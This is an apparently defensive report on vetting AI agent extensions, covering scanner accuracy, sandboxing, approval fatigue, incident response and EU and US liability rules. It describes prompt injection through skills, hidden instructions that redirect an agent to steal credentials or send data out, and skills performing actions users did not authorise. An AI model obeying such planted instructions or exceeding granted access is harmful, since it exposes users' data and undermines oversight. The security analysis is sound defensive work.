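To measure how many attacks a scanner misses, researchers need a collection of skills that they know to be malicious. Guo and colleagues built one with 3,944 skills. They found 703 on public sites and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214, based on real malware and real prompt injections. Guo and colleagues kept a generated skill only if it showed its intended behaviour in a sandbox, or if an AI agent recognised the attack and refused. They added 4,000 popular ClawHub skills as harmless examples and tested 12 scanner configurations. These are six of them:

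| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, patterns only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that found the most malicious skills also raised the most false alarms, so customers have to weigh missed malicious skills against false alarms. Guo and colleagues also tried tools designed for other purposes. One of them, Attention Tracker, flagged every malicious skill, but it also flagged all 4,000 harmless ones.

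Attacks in written instructions were harder to find than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but only 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. Cisco's pattern matching found 46.9% and 18.7%, respectively. Harmless skills also tell the agent what role to take and how to answer, so a scanner has to distinguish instructions that serve the skill's purpose from those that don't.

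The results also depend heavily on which malicious skills researchers use. On the 703 skills from public sites, VirusTotal found 87.9%, up from 21.6%, and Snyk's scanner found 77.2%, up from 28.7%, while AI-Infra-Guard fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. Two accounts had published 81% of those 703 skills, and most of the skills tried to install malware in a similar way. VirusTotal found 99.3% of the skills that installed malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials in other ways.

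A customer who wants protection from common attacks might therefore reasonably value VirusTotal more than the main table suggests. A company that expects a targeted attack should give more weight to the full benchmark, because the attacker would have no reason to copy an old campaign.

VirusTotal's rate of false alarms is probably higher than the study measured. Guo and colleagues treated the 4,000 popular skills as harmless, partly because they had passed ClawHub's screening, for which OpenClaw had used VirusTotal. Skills that VirusTotal flagged as malicious were therefore less likely to be in the sample.

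Snyk's own test of its scanner gave a much better result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that the scanner's critical-level checks found 90% to 100% of their confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. But they had used the same scanner to find those malicious skills, so the test could not count any that the scanner had missed. Snyk's test also used language models, whereas Guo and colleagues list the version they tested as pattern-based, so the two teams may have tested different configurations.

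Researchers have got malicious skills past scanners, so a customer should not treat any scanner as a complete defence.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malicious extensions are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A marketplace has 10,000 skills, and 16 are malicious, which is close to the rate in the study that confirmed 157. The scanner's results would be:

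- Malicious skills flagged: 16 × 0.95 ≈ 15
- Harmless skills flagged: 9,984 × 0.05 ≈ 499
- Share of flags that are right: 15 ÷ (15 + 499) ≈ 3%

The scanner has the same error rates in each row of the next table. Only the number of malicious skills changes.

| Malicious skills in 10,000 | Correct flags | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 514 | 3% |
| 190 | 181 | 671 | 27% |
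| 500 | 475 | 950 | 50% |

The middle row uses the 1.9% that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed. The last row's rate is close to the 5.2% of skills in which Liu and colleagues saw strong signs of malicious intent. Because the true rate is unknown, no one can say exactly how likely a flagged extension is to be malicious, even when the scanner's error rates are known.

False alarms take up a lot of reviewers' time, since the researchers who checked Liu and colleagues' scanner spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that rate, a reviewer would need roughly 130 to 260 hours to go through 514 flags and find 15 malicious skills. Reviewers with that much work may start dismissing flags without reading them, which would let malicious skills through.

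A scanner can look much more accurate in a benchmark than in use because the benchmark can contain a much larger share of malicious skills. In Guo and colleagues' test, 80.5% of the skills the Sentry scanner flagged were malicious, but about half of all the skills tested were malicious. With the same error rates and only 16 malicious skills in 10,000, the scanner would flag about 2,355 skills, and fewer than 1% of those would be malicious.

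ClawHub's data fits this pattern. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills there, and ClawScan classified only 150 of them, about 3%, as malicious. Many of the others had a "suspicious" flag, which is a weaker label, so the 3% figure is not a strict measure of error. But it does show that customers should expect most flagged skills on ClawHub not to be malware.

A marketplace can increase the share of its flags that are correct by scanning a group of skills in which malicious ones are more common. That group might be skills that handle credentials and come from new publishers. The marketplace would still need to check a random sample of the other skills, because an attacker may not fit the profile.

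### What a clean result justifies

A clean result means that a particular scanner flagged nothing as serious in a particular version of an extension. That is a good reason to continue the assessment, but not enough to justify giving the extension access to payroll records, for example. For an extension with no access to files, credentials or the network, the scan may be most of the assessment.

The more malicious skills a scanner misses, the less a clean result lowers the risk. If 5% of the skills in a marketplace are malicious, a clean result from the scanner that catches 95% of them lowers the chance that a skill is malicious to about 0.3%. With VirusTotal's error rates from Guo and colleagues' full benchmark, the chance falls only to about 4%. The customer would learn very little from the second result, even though both skills would carry the same "clean" label.

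Customers should also check what the label means. OpenClaw says that "clean" on ClawHub means the system found no blocking issue, and about a third of the skills that ClawScan rated clean in May had a warning from SkillSpector. ClawHub shows "No VirusTotal findings" when it has no results from the antivirus engines to summarise, which a customer could easily read as a successful test. Before relying on a clean result, customers should find out which scanner produced it, when it ran and on which version. A scan of a remote server may cover only the tool descriptions and some of the server's responses, not its code.

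A flag justifies delaying installation until someone has read the finding and compared it with the extension's purpose. If the finding is ordinary behavior, such as a database connector reading a database password, the reviewer can record the reason and continue with the installation. If nobody can explain the finding, the company should refuse the extension, since it can choose a different one without proving that the publisher is malicious.

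## What an extension can reach and how to limit it

An extension can pass every scan and still do damage if an attacker later takes it over or manipulates it, so customers also need to know what it can reach. Skills, editor extensions and local MCP servers usually run with ambient authority, the access they inherit from a session or user account. They don't have to present a permission for each task. When one tries to open a file, the operating system only checks whether the user's account may open it. If a manager's account can open the payroll folder, an agent running under that account can open it too, even while following a skill for formatting slides.

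### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its access for them. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Customers used its compiler, a program that prepares other programs to run, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler could also write to its own folder, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

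The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler's code was correct until someone gave it the extra permission. After that, it had access from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's solution is to give a program a "capability", a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer could then have passed on only the access they already had.

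An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because any text it reads may contain instructions. In the bookkeeper's case, the supplier's note can make the assistant use the bookkeeper's access for the supplier, even if the accounting extension isn't malicious.

An honest extension can also do more than the user asked. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that examines a code repository, collects details of the user's computer and sends a report to a server. This is fine if the user asked for a shared report, but excessive if the user wanted a summary on their own computer. The researchers looked for such actions in 68,312 skills, partly by removing an action and checking whether the task still worked. They found that 6,590 (9.6%) did something the request did not authorise or need.

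They also rewrote skills so that these actions would run only when the request called for them. In tests, this reduced the excess actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task still worked. However, the new conditions are instructions in SKILL.md, so they work only if the model follows them, and they protect better against a careless publisher than against an attacker.

### What 6,309 skills can reach

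In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues reported what 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, could reach. A language model read every file in each skill and recorded the kinds of access it found evidence of.

| Access | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Connecting to the network | 31% |
| Using credentials | 13% |

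A skill that can run shell commands can usually also read files and connect to the network, so the lower rows probably understate what these skills could do. The table also lists only what each skill appears to use, even if its session allows more. A skill that contains only writing advice may run in a session with a shell and saved passwords, and a hostile update to the skill could use both.

Pandey and colleagues scored each skill's exposure from 0 to 10, separately from its threat verdict, based on how far its access extends and on factors such as how independently it acts. About a quarter of the skills (1,621) scored 7 or more, and about one in twenty (338) were judged "suspicious" or "malicious". Of the 1,621 highly exposed skills, 1,306 (about four in five) had no threat verdict, so a reviewer who looked only for malice would have passed them.

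These were probably not all hidden malware. The researchers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills without a threat verdict and found no missed threats, which suggests the scanner missed threats in at most about 2% of such skills. But only about 30 of the 140 would have been highly exposed, so the check is weaker evidence about that group.

Skills that combine certain kinds of access deserve attention first. The researchers found 397 skills that could both use credentials and connect to the network. In another count, 628 could reach private data, read untrusted content and send information out, which together are enough for a prompt injection attack to steal data. A marketplace could have people read the skills in groups of this size.

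Xiong and Zhang found evidence of privileged access in 85.06% of the ClawHub skills they could read. Pandey and colleagues found at least one kind of elevated access in 70% of their sample. The teams used different samples and definitions, but both found that such access is normal.

The exact percentages may not apply to either marketplace as a whole. Pandey and colleagues excluded the most popular skills and the unused ones, and one publisher made 266 of the skills they included. When they scanned 89 skills again, the threat verdict stayed the same only 84% of the time. They had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand, so the number that are malicious is unknown.

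Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outside group has evaluated the scanner. The researchers have not released the scoring rubric, so outsiders can't check why a skill scored 7 rather than 4. The "quarter with serious exposure" figure is therefore weaker evidence than the figures for shell or network access, which another team could test on its own sample.

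### Why declaring tools restricts nothing

A skill's publisher can list tools in the allowed-tools field at the top of SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines the field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", although the name suggests that the skill can't use any others. The field is experimental, and support varies between products.

In Claude Code, the agent can use the tools that a skill lists without asking the user, according to Anthropic. This pre-approval ends when the user sends another message. Every other tool remains available under the user's normal permission settings. For example, if a note-taking skill lists only a file-reading tool, the agent can still run a shell command for that skill, but the user may have to approve it. If the publisher adds the shell to the list, the agent can run the command without asking.

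Pandey and colleagues could read this part of the file in 6,061 skills, of which only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. Of these declarations, 457 (59%) understated what the skill could do, 304 (39%) overstated it, and 157 of these did both. The other 166 matched. The comparison left out credentials because the format has no software-checkable way to declare them.

If a publisher leaves the shell out of a skill's allowed-tools list, a reviewer may think the skill is safer than it is, but the user may still see a permission prompt. If the publisher lists the shell when the skill doesn't need it, the user loses that prompt for no benefit. A company can prevent this loss in Claude Code with a setting that ignores the allowed-tools lists in personal and project skills.

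### Checking claims against code and instructions

Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV), a method from the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares what a publisher says about a skill with what the skill contains. It uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading a file or sending data. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, describe two sets: the declared capabilities, D, from the skill's description and settings, and the actual capabilities, A, from its code and instructions. Suppose that:

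- D = {read files, send data}
- A = {read files, read credentials}

In this example, reading credentials is an undeclared capability because the extension uses it without declaring it, and sending data is an unused one because the extension declares it but doesn't use it. Ordinary code analysis finds some capabilities, and a language model finds others in the extension's written text.

The researchers applied BIV to 49,943 skills from ClawHub and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. This figure isn't comparable to the 59% for inaccurate tool lists, because BIV covers every skill and also considers each skill's ordinary description.

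Most mismatches seemed to come from poor documentation. BIV classified 163,754 of them by cause, attributing 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. These percentages count mismatches, and one skill can have many. BIV rated 8.8% of the skills as malicious, while Pandey and colleagues gave 5.4% a threat verdict.

BIV attributed hostile intent to 96% of mismatches involving instructions that manipulate the agent, 56% of those involving credentials, and 10% of those involving files. So a reviewer can reasonably ask a publisher to document an undeclared file read, but should block a skill with an undeclared instruction to override the user until someone has investigated it.

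Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, an article from Palo Alto Networks' research group, reports that two patterns cover 88% of the skills with multi-step attacks. In one, the skill steals a credential and sends it out. In the other, it takes control of the agent before sending data out. The research paper gives 70.5%, which is the better figure because the 88% seems to come from adding the counts for the two patterns, which counts skills with both patterns twice.

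Nobody checked the intent labels by hand, so the finding that most mismatches are accidental depends on automated judgements. BIV also records that a skill sends data but not where, so it can't distinguish the skill's own service from an attacker's server. In a test on 404 malicious skills, most of them artificial, BIV found 93% overall but only 64% of the 44 real ones. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products, so it has an interest in promoting checks like this one.

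A skill can also pass BIV by stating in its description that it reads credentials and sends data. The check may help a reviewer judge the description, but the customer still has to limit the skill's access by other means.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox can enforce limits even if the extension's publisher is dishonest. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features and covers any programs that a command starts. The agent can read and change files in its working folder but can't change files elsewhere. Its internet traffic goes through a proxy that allows connections only to approved servers.

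Customers need to limit both the agent's network access and its file access. Without the network limit, a compromised agent could send out any file it can read, and without the file limit, it could change system files. A limit that blocks changes to files may still allow reading them, so customers should also test whether the agent can read passwords and keys outside its working folder.

The NSA recommends isolating each MCP tool and blocking its access to files and internal networks it doesn't need. It also recommends a proxy that allows only specific addresses and kinds of request. The proxy would stop an extension from contacting an attacker's server, but not from sending data through an approved service. If staff can share documents publicly through an approved website, the agent may be able to do the same. A sandbox on the customer's computer also can't control what a remote MCP server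 does with the data it receives.

The evidence that sandboxes save effort is stronger than the evidence that they stop attacks. Anthropic's engineering team reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use because the agent could work freely inside the boundary, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

Sandboxes also take work to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. For example, if a developer adds a new package source, the installation may fail until someone approves the address. If this happens often, developers may turn the sandbox off.

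### Narrow credentials and approved lists

For a remote server, the most important limit is the account the customer connects. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. This often means creating a separate account for the extension, with read-only access to a few records, instead of connecting an employee's own account.

Credentials should also expire soon. An attacker who steals a one-hour credential can use it for at most an hour, unless they can also renew it. The NSA warns that MCP recommends expiry but doesn't require it, and doesn't specify how to revoke a credential, so customers have to check how each service handles expiry and revocation. With short-lived credentials, users may have to sign in more often, and a long task may fail halfway through.

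Companies can also separate extensions by how sensitive their data is. The NSA suggests grouping tools that handle public information, such as weather data, separately from those that handle health or financial records. This helps prevent confused-deputy attacks, because malicious text from a public website can't make an agent misuse a payroll tool that isn't in the same session.

An approved list limits which extensions staff can install. A private registry also stores the company's own reviewed copies, so a publisher can't replace them. However, staff have to wait for reviews, and the company has to update its copies itself when security fixes come out. If the wait is too long, people may install extensions without permission, so the NSA recommends scanning the network for unauthorised MCP servers. It also recommends keeping an internal registry of the MCP servers a company runs itself.

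Neither a list nor a registry limits what an approved extension can do. In Microsoft's finance example, the server was already on the approved list.

A company needs logs to find out what happened in an attack, although logs don't stop the attack. The NSA recommends adding a hash of the result to the record of each tool call where possible. Logs can contain private data, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

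### Confirmation prompts and approval fatigue

A confirmation prompt lets a person stop a harmful action just before it happens. But people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the product's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A controlled test, for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, gives stronger evidence. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

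Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The test also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode would interrupt safe work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that stop less often can do more. Even so, the gap is large enough that customers should not rely on a person to catch a bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. They shouldn't rely only on the classifier either, since it missed about one in nine dangerous commands.

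Anthropic also commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09% even without permission checks or other safeguards, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode added.

Many users also remove permission prompts themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

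Approval prompts may work better when they are rare and concern a decision users understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is poor work rather than unsafe, but they evidently pay more attention to it.

### An example: a calendar skill

Suppose a company wants to use a skill that finds a time when colleagues are free and books a meeting. The skill contains instructions and a short script. If an employee simply copied it into their agent's skills folder, it would run with the agent's access to email, documents and saved keys. The company gives it much less:

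| Access | What the company allows |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Seeing when colleagues are busy, without event titles, and creating events |
| Files | One working folder, with no access to the user's other files |
| Network | Connections to the company's calendar gateway only |
| Credentials | None inside the sandbox; the gateway adds a calendar token that lasts an hour |
| Other tools | None, apart from running the skill's own script |

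The gateway is a small program that the company runs outside the sandbox. It rejects events with guests from outside the company, limits how many events the skill can create in an hour, and logs each request.

The company puts these limits in its own settings and software, not in the skill. Claude Code lets a publisher list tools that the agent may not use while a skill is active, but a hostile publisher could delete that list in an update. Anthropic lets companies share permission settings with all their developers, and a rule in those settings that blocks a tool applies to every skill.

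Suppose the publisher releases a hostile version and the company installs it by mistake. The rule that lets the agent run the script doesn't help, because the script has changed. The table shows what the other limits do.

| What the hostile version tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the user's login keys | The sandbox blocks it |
| Install a program that starts when the user logs in | The sandbox blocks it |
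| Send data to the attacker's server | The proxy blocks it |
| Copy the calendar token | It fails because the token never enters the sandbox |
| Invite the attacker to an event that contains private text | The gateway rejects the outside guest |
| Create a fake meeting with a link to a false sign-in page | It works |
| Put misleading instructions in the conversation | It works |

The fake meeting is dangerous because colleagues tend to trust an internal invitation. If one of them enters a password on the false page, the attacker gets a credential that the skill could never reach. The gateway could remove links from events, but then the skill couldn't add links to video calls.

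The misleading instructions can still affect the agent after the task ends. In Claude Code, a skill's text stays in the conversation after its pre-approved permissions have ended, according to Anthropic. If the employee later connects email in the same session, the agent could follow an instruction in that text to forward messages. The company should therefore run the skill in a separate session and close that session afterwards.

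With these limits, the skill can't arrange meetings with customers, and without event titles it can't suggest which meeting to move. If staff need to invite customers, the company could allow outside guests but require approval each time. The approval prompt should show the full guest list and event text, and it would appear rarely enough that people might read it.

### Responding to a malicious extension

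When a company finds a malicious extension, someone may want to delete it immediately. That can destroy evidence and still leave the attacker with access. A safer order is:

1. Stop the extension. The company disables it for everyone, blocks its server, and ends every session that has loaded it. It disconnects any computer where the extension ran without a sandbox.
2. Save evidence. Investigators keep a copy of the extension, its version and hash, and the relevant logs.
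3. Remove its access. Administrators revoke its tokens at each connected service, and replace every password and key it could have read. They do this from a clean computer, since an infected one could expose the new credentials.
4. Search for what it left behind. This includes startup programs, login keys, changed agent settings and other extensions it may have installed.
5. Find out what it did. Investigators use the logs to trace which records it read or changed, then correct the changes and tell the people affected.
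6. Delete the extension and report it to the marketplace. The company installs a replacement only after a new review.

An inventory makes the first step much faster. Logs matter most in the fifth, because without them the company may have to assume that the attacker read everything the extension could reach.

Deleting an extension's files often leaves its access in place because much of that access is stored elsewhere. When a user connects an extension to an online service, the service keeps its own record of the permission. A token that an attacker has copied may keep working until it expires or someone revokes it. The extension may also have installed something separate, as in the Cursor incident, where the attacker's scripts could survive an uninstall. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that writes lasting settings for the agent, although none of the skills'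 other files mention the script. Deleting such a skill would not undo the settings already written.

The agent can also keep an extension's instructions after the extension is deleted. In Claude Code, deleting a skill's folder removes the skill from the list, but text the agent has already loaded stays in the conversation. When the conversation gets too long, Claude Code summarises it and can add back the start of recently used skills. Ending the session is safer than telling the agent to ignore the skill.

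Claude Code can download the skills a user has enabled in their online Claude account. Anthropic warns that if the user deletes one from the computer but leaves it enabled online, the next sync will download it again. During active use, that can happen within about ten minutes. To prevent this, the user has to turn the skill off in the account.

Standing approvals can also remain after an extension is removed. If a user allowed all Python programs so that one skill would run smoothly, that rule stays in the user's settings, where other extensions can use it. Investigators should delete such rules along with the extension. They should also confirm that each connected service now rejects the old token, because a service may remove a connection from its settings page before the token stops working.

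## Who is responsible for vetting

Checking extensions and removing malicious ones both cost money. Vendors, marketplaces, publishers and customers can each give fair reasons why another party should do the checking and pay when it fails.

### The case for each party

The vendor has the clearest duty to vet the third-party code in its own product. Its developers chose that code and know the exact versions, and one fix from them protects every customer. No vendor can read all the outside code it ships, but it can use fewer packages, pin their versions, and wait before adopting new releases.

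A marketplace can protect every user with one check, and it can see patterns that a single customer can't, such as 85 malicious skills from one publisher. It also controls the files that users download. When an attacker replaced files in Cursor's cache, only Cursor could have secured that cache. However, a marketplace with tens of thousands of listings has to rely on scanners, which make many mistakes. Making marketplaces liable only for extensions they had reviewed might also backfire, because it would give them a reason to review fewer.

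Publishers know their own code, so they can often prevent flaws with the least effort. This is a good reason to hold a company responsible for a connector it sells. But holding every publisher responsible wouldn't stop hostile ones, who will ignore any duty, and would be unfair to unpaid open-source maintainers, who have promised nothing. The MIT licence, one of the most common, supplies software "as is", without any warranty. A volunteer who shares a library under that licence may not know that a vendor has built a paid product on it. If volunteers had to answer for such uses, many would reasonably stop publishing.

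Only the customer decides which accounts and folders an extension can reach, so the customer should be responsible for that decision. But customers usually can't inspect a remote server or the packages inside a product, and a small company may have no one qualified to assess them. Approval prompts don't solve this, because people who see many of them tend to stop reading them.

The fairest way to divide responsibility for vetting is by what each party controls. The vendor is responsible for the parts it chose and the access its product lets extensions have. The marketplace is responsible for the files it delivers and the labels it puts on them, and the customer is responsible for the access it grants. A commercial publisher is responsible for its code and publishing accounts. When a volunteer wrote the code, the company that makes money from it should vet it.

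### What labels and standard terms promise

Marketplaces often make their reviews sound more reassuring than their contracts do. Standard software terms usually provide third-party extensions "as is", leave the publisher responsible for them, and cap the vendor's or marketplace's liability, commonly at one year's fees. With that cap, a customer that pays €12,000 a year and loses €200,000 in an incident would recover at most 6% of its loss.

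Neither Anthropic's "Verified" label nor ClawHub's "clean" label guarantees that an extension is safe. OpenAI has a team that approves plug-ins, but a customer who wants to hold OpenAI to that approval would need a promise in the contract. If the contract makes only the publisher responsible, and the publisher is an anonymous account, the customer may have nobody to claim from.

Consumer protection laws in the EU and the US forbid misleading claims. A marketplace that says it scans every release therefore has to do so, but it doesn't have to promise that the scans will detect problems.

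### When the EU rules take effect

EU law adds duties that a contract cannot remove. They start at different times:

| Rule | Takes effect |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | September 11, 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | For products released after December 8, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 25(4): high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: due diligence, SBOMs and most other duties | December 11, 2027 |
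| AI Act, Article 25(4): AI in certain regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Most duties fall on the "manufacturer", which for an AI product is usually the vendor. The vendor must exercise due diligence when it builds in third-party components, so that they don't compromise the product's security. This duty also covers free open-source components whose developers have no duties under the Act.

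The Act's introduction suggests four checks and says that the right level depends on the component's risk:

- whether the component has a CE marking, which indicates that its manufacturer declares that it meets EU rules
- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests.

A vendor that adopted the malicious LiteLLM release within minutes could have checked the project's update history and the vulnerability databases and found nothing wrong, because the project was active and nobody had reported the backdoor yet. Testing the package itself might have exposed it. The Act mentions "one or more" of these checks, so it is unclear whether a vendor could skip testing a package that handles credentials.

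A vendor that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it has written. This gives volunteer maintainers some help in return for their work. The vendor must keep handling vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

The vendor must also draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), but the SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies. It could leave out LiteLLM if another package brought LiteLLM into the product. CISA's voluntary guidance is stricter on this point. EU authorities can demand the SBOM, but the vendor doesn't have to give it to customers.

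The reporting duties already apply, including to products that were on the market before the Act. A vendor must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix, and a final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. The vendor must also inform affected users.

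An incident is severe if, for example, it could lead to malicious code running on a user's systems. The attack on Cursor's marketplace, which came seven weeks after reporting began, appears to fit that definition. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the EU's reporting platform does not yet record when a vendor became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Vendors therefore need their own records to show that they met the reporting deadline.

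Vendors that break the main rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

#### Open-source projects and marketplaces

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, an open-source developer's obligations depend on their role. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on this in July 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act doesn't cover a person who offers free software without making money from it, and a donation link on their website doesn't normally change that. A company that charges for open-source software has the same obligations as any other manufacturer.

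An "open-source software steward" falls between these two. It is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping that software viable. Some foundations will qualify. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and meet limited reporting duties, but the Cyber Resilience Act exempts it from fines. The article that creates these duties takes effect in December 2027.

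Under the Act, a commercial distributor must check for the CE marking and stop supplying a product if it has reason to believe the product breaks the rules. Hosting software in an open repository does not by itself make a registry a distributor, so a free registry such as PyPI probably isn't one. A free marketplace that a vendor runs to make its paid product more attractive is harder to classify.

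#### What the Act may not reach

The Act mainly covers software that users install or run on their own systems. Orrick reports that software users only access remotely usually falls outside it. The exception is remote processing that the vendor developed or commissioned and that its product needs to perform a function. A remote MCP server from an independent publisher would not normally meet that test. A separate EU network security law covers medium-sized and large cloud providers, but the Act is weakest for extensions whose code customers can't inspect.

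It is also hard to say who is responsible for vetting extensions that customers add later. The due diligence duty concerns components that the vendor integrates, so it probably doesn't cover a skill that a customer's employee installs afterwards. However, the vendor must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable use, and if a product has a marketplace, customers will foreseeably install extensions from it. Nobody yet knows how much vetting that requires.

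### Article 25(4) of the AI Act

The AI Act has a more specific rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of such a system and any third party that supplies tools, components or models for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that the rule therefore applies to suppliers as well as to the companies that operate high-risk systems.

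Suppliers that publish their tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need to make this agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages them to document their work instead. The provider keeps all its own duties, so if it uses an open-source MCP server, it has to find any information the supplier doesn't provide.

The exemption from Article 25(4)'s written agreement requirement doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, even those under an open-source licence. A vendor can download many such models without contacting the publisher, and Article 25(4) doesn't specify how the two would then make a written agreement.

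Most chatbots and coding assistants are not high-risk, so the rule will not apply to most extensions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, delayed the rule's start for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. It also allows fines for breaches of Article 25(4).

### The Product Liability Directive

Authorities enforce the duties in both of those laws, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, lets injured people claim compensation. They must prove that a product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts will presume a defect in some cases, such as when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

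Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products released after December 9, 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to December 8, so the directive now also covers products released on December 9.

The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs as an online service, so it covers remote software that the Cyber Resilience Act may not. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to its introduction as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris. However, it does not treat "information" as a product. A skill that contains only written instructions could count as information or as software, and the directive doesn't address such files.

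Vendors are liable for defective components within their control, even if someone else wrote them. A component is within a vendor's control if the vendor authorises or consents to its integration or connection. A vendor that approves an extension for its own marketplace may have given that consent, but courts have yet to decide this.

The component's manufacturer can be liable too, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The directive excludes non-commercial open-source software to avoid hampering innovation and research, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A vendor that builds a free component into a paid product is still liable for that component.

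The Product Liability Directive also removes or limits several common defences. A vendor can't reduce its liability by showing that an attacker contributed to the damage, or exclude liability to the injured person by contract. If a defect came from an update within its control, it can't avoid liability by arguing that the original release was safe. If the vendor is outside the EU, the injured person may be able to claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

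The main limitation for victims of backdoors is the kind of damage covered. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is any data used for work. Most of the backdoors in AI extensions have copied data rather than destroyed it, so many victims would have to use data protection or contract law instead.

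### The United States

The US has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. CISA's SBOM guidance and the NSA's advice on MCP are voluntary, so a vendor can ignore both unless a customer's contract requires them.

The federal government could demand more as a customer, but it has relaxed its rules. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain a statement from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. It withdrew that requirement in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. Agencies now set their own requirements based on risk, and can still ask for the statement or a software bill of materials (SBOM).

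State laws on frontier AI barely cover extensions. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither requires vendors to vet plug-ins. They might apply if a malicious extension contributed to a catastrophe, but normally not if it stole one customer's files. That customer would have to rely on the contract, on state law about negligence or defective products, or on a regulator's action against misleading security claims.

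### Contract terms that make vetting enforceable

Contracts also matter in the EU, because the Cyber Resilience Act lets buyers ask for more than the legal minimum. The time limits below are examples that buyers should adjust to their own risks.

| Term | What the customer could ask for |
|---|---|
| Component disclosure | An SBOM for every release, including transitive dependencies, and a list of all MCP servers and skills |
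| Notice of changes | Thirty days' notice of a new publisher, a new remote server or a request for more access, with an exception for urgent fixes |
| Time limits for fixes | Two days to fix or disable a component that attackers are exploiting, and 14 days for other serious flaws |
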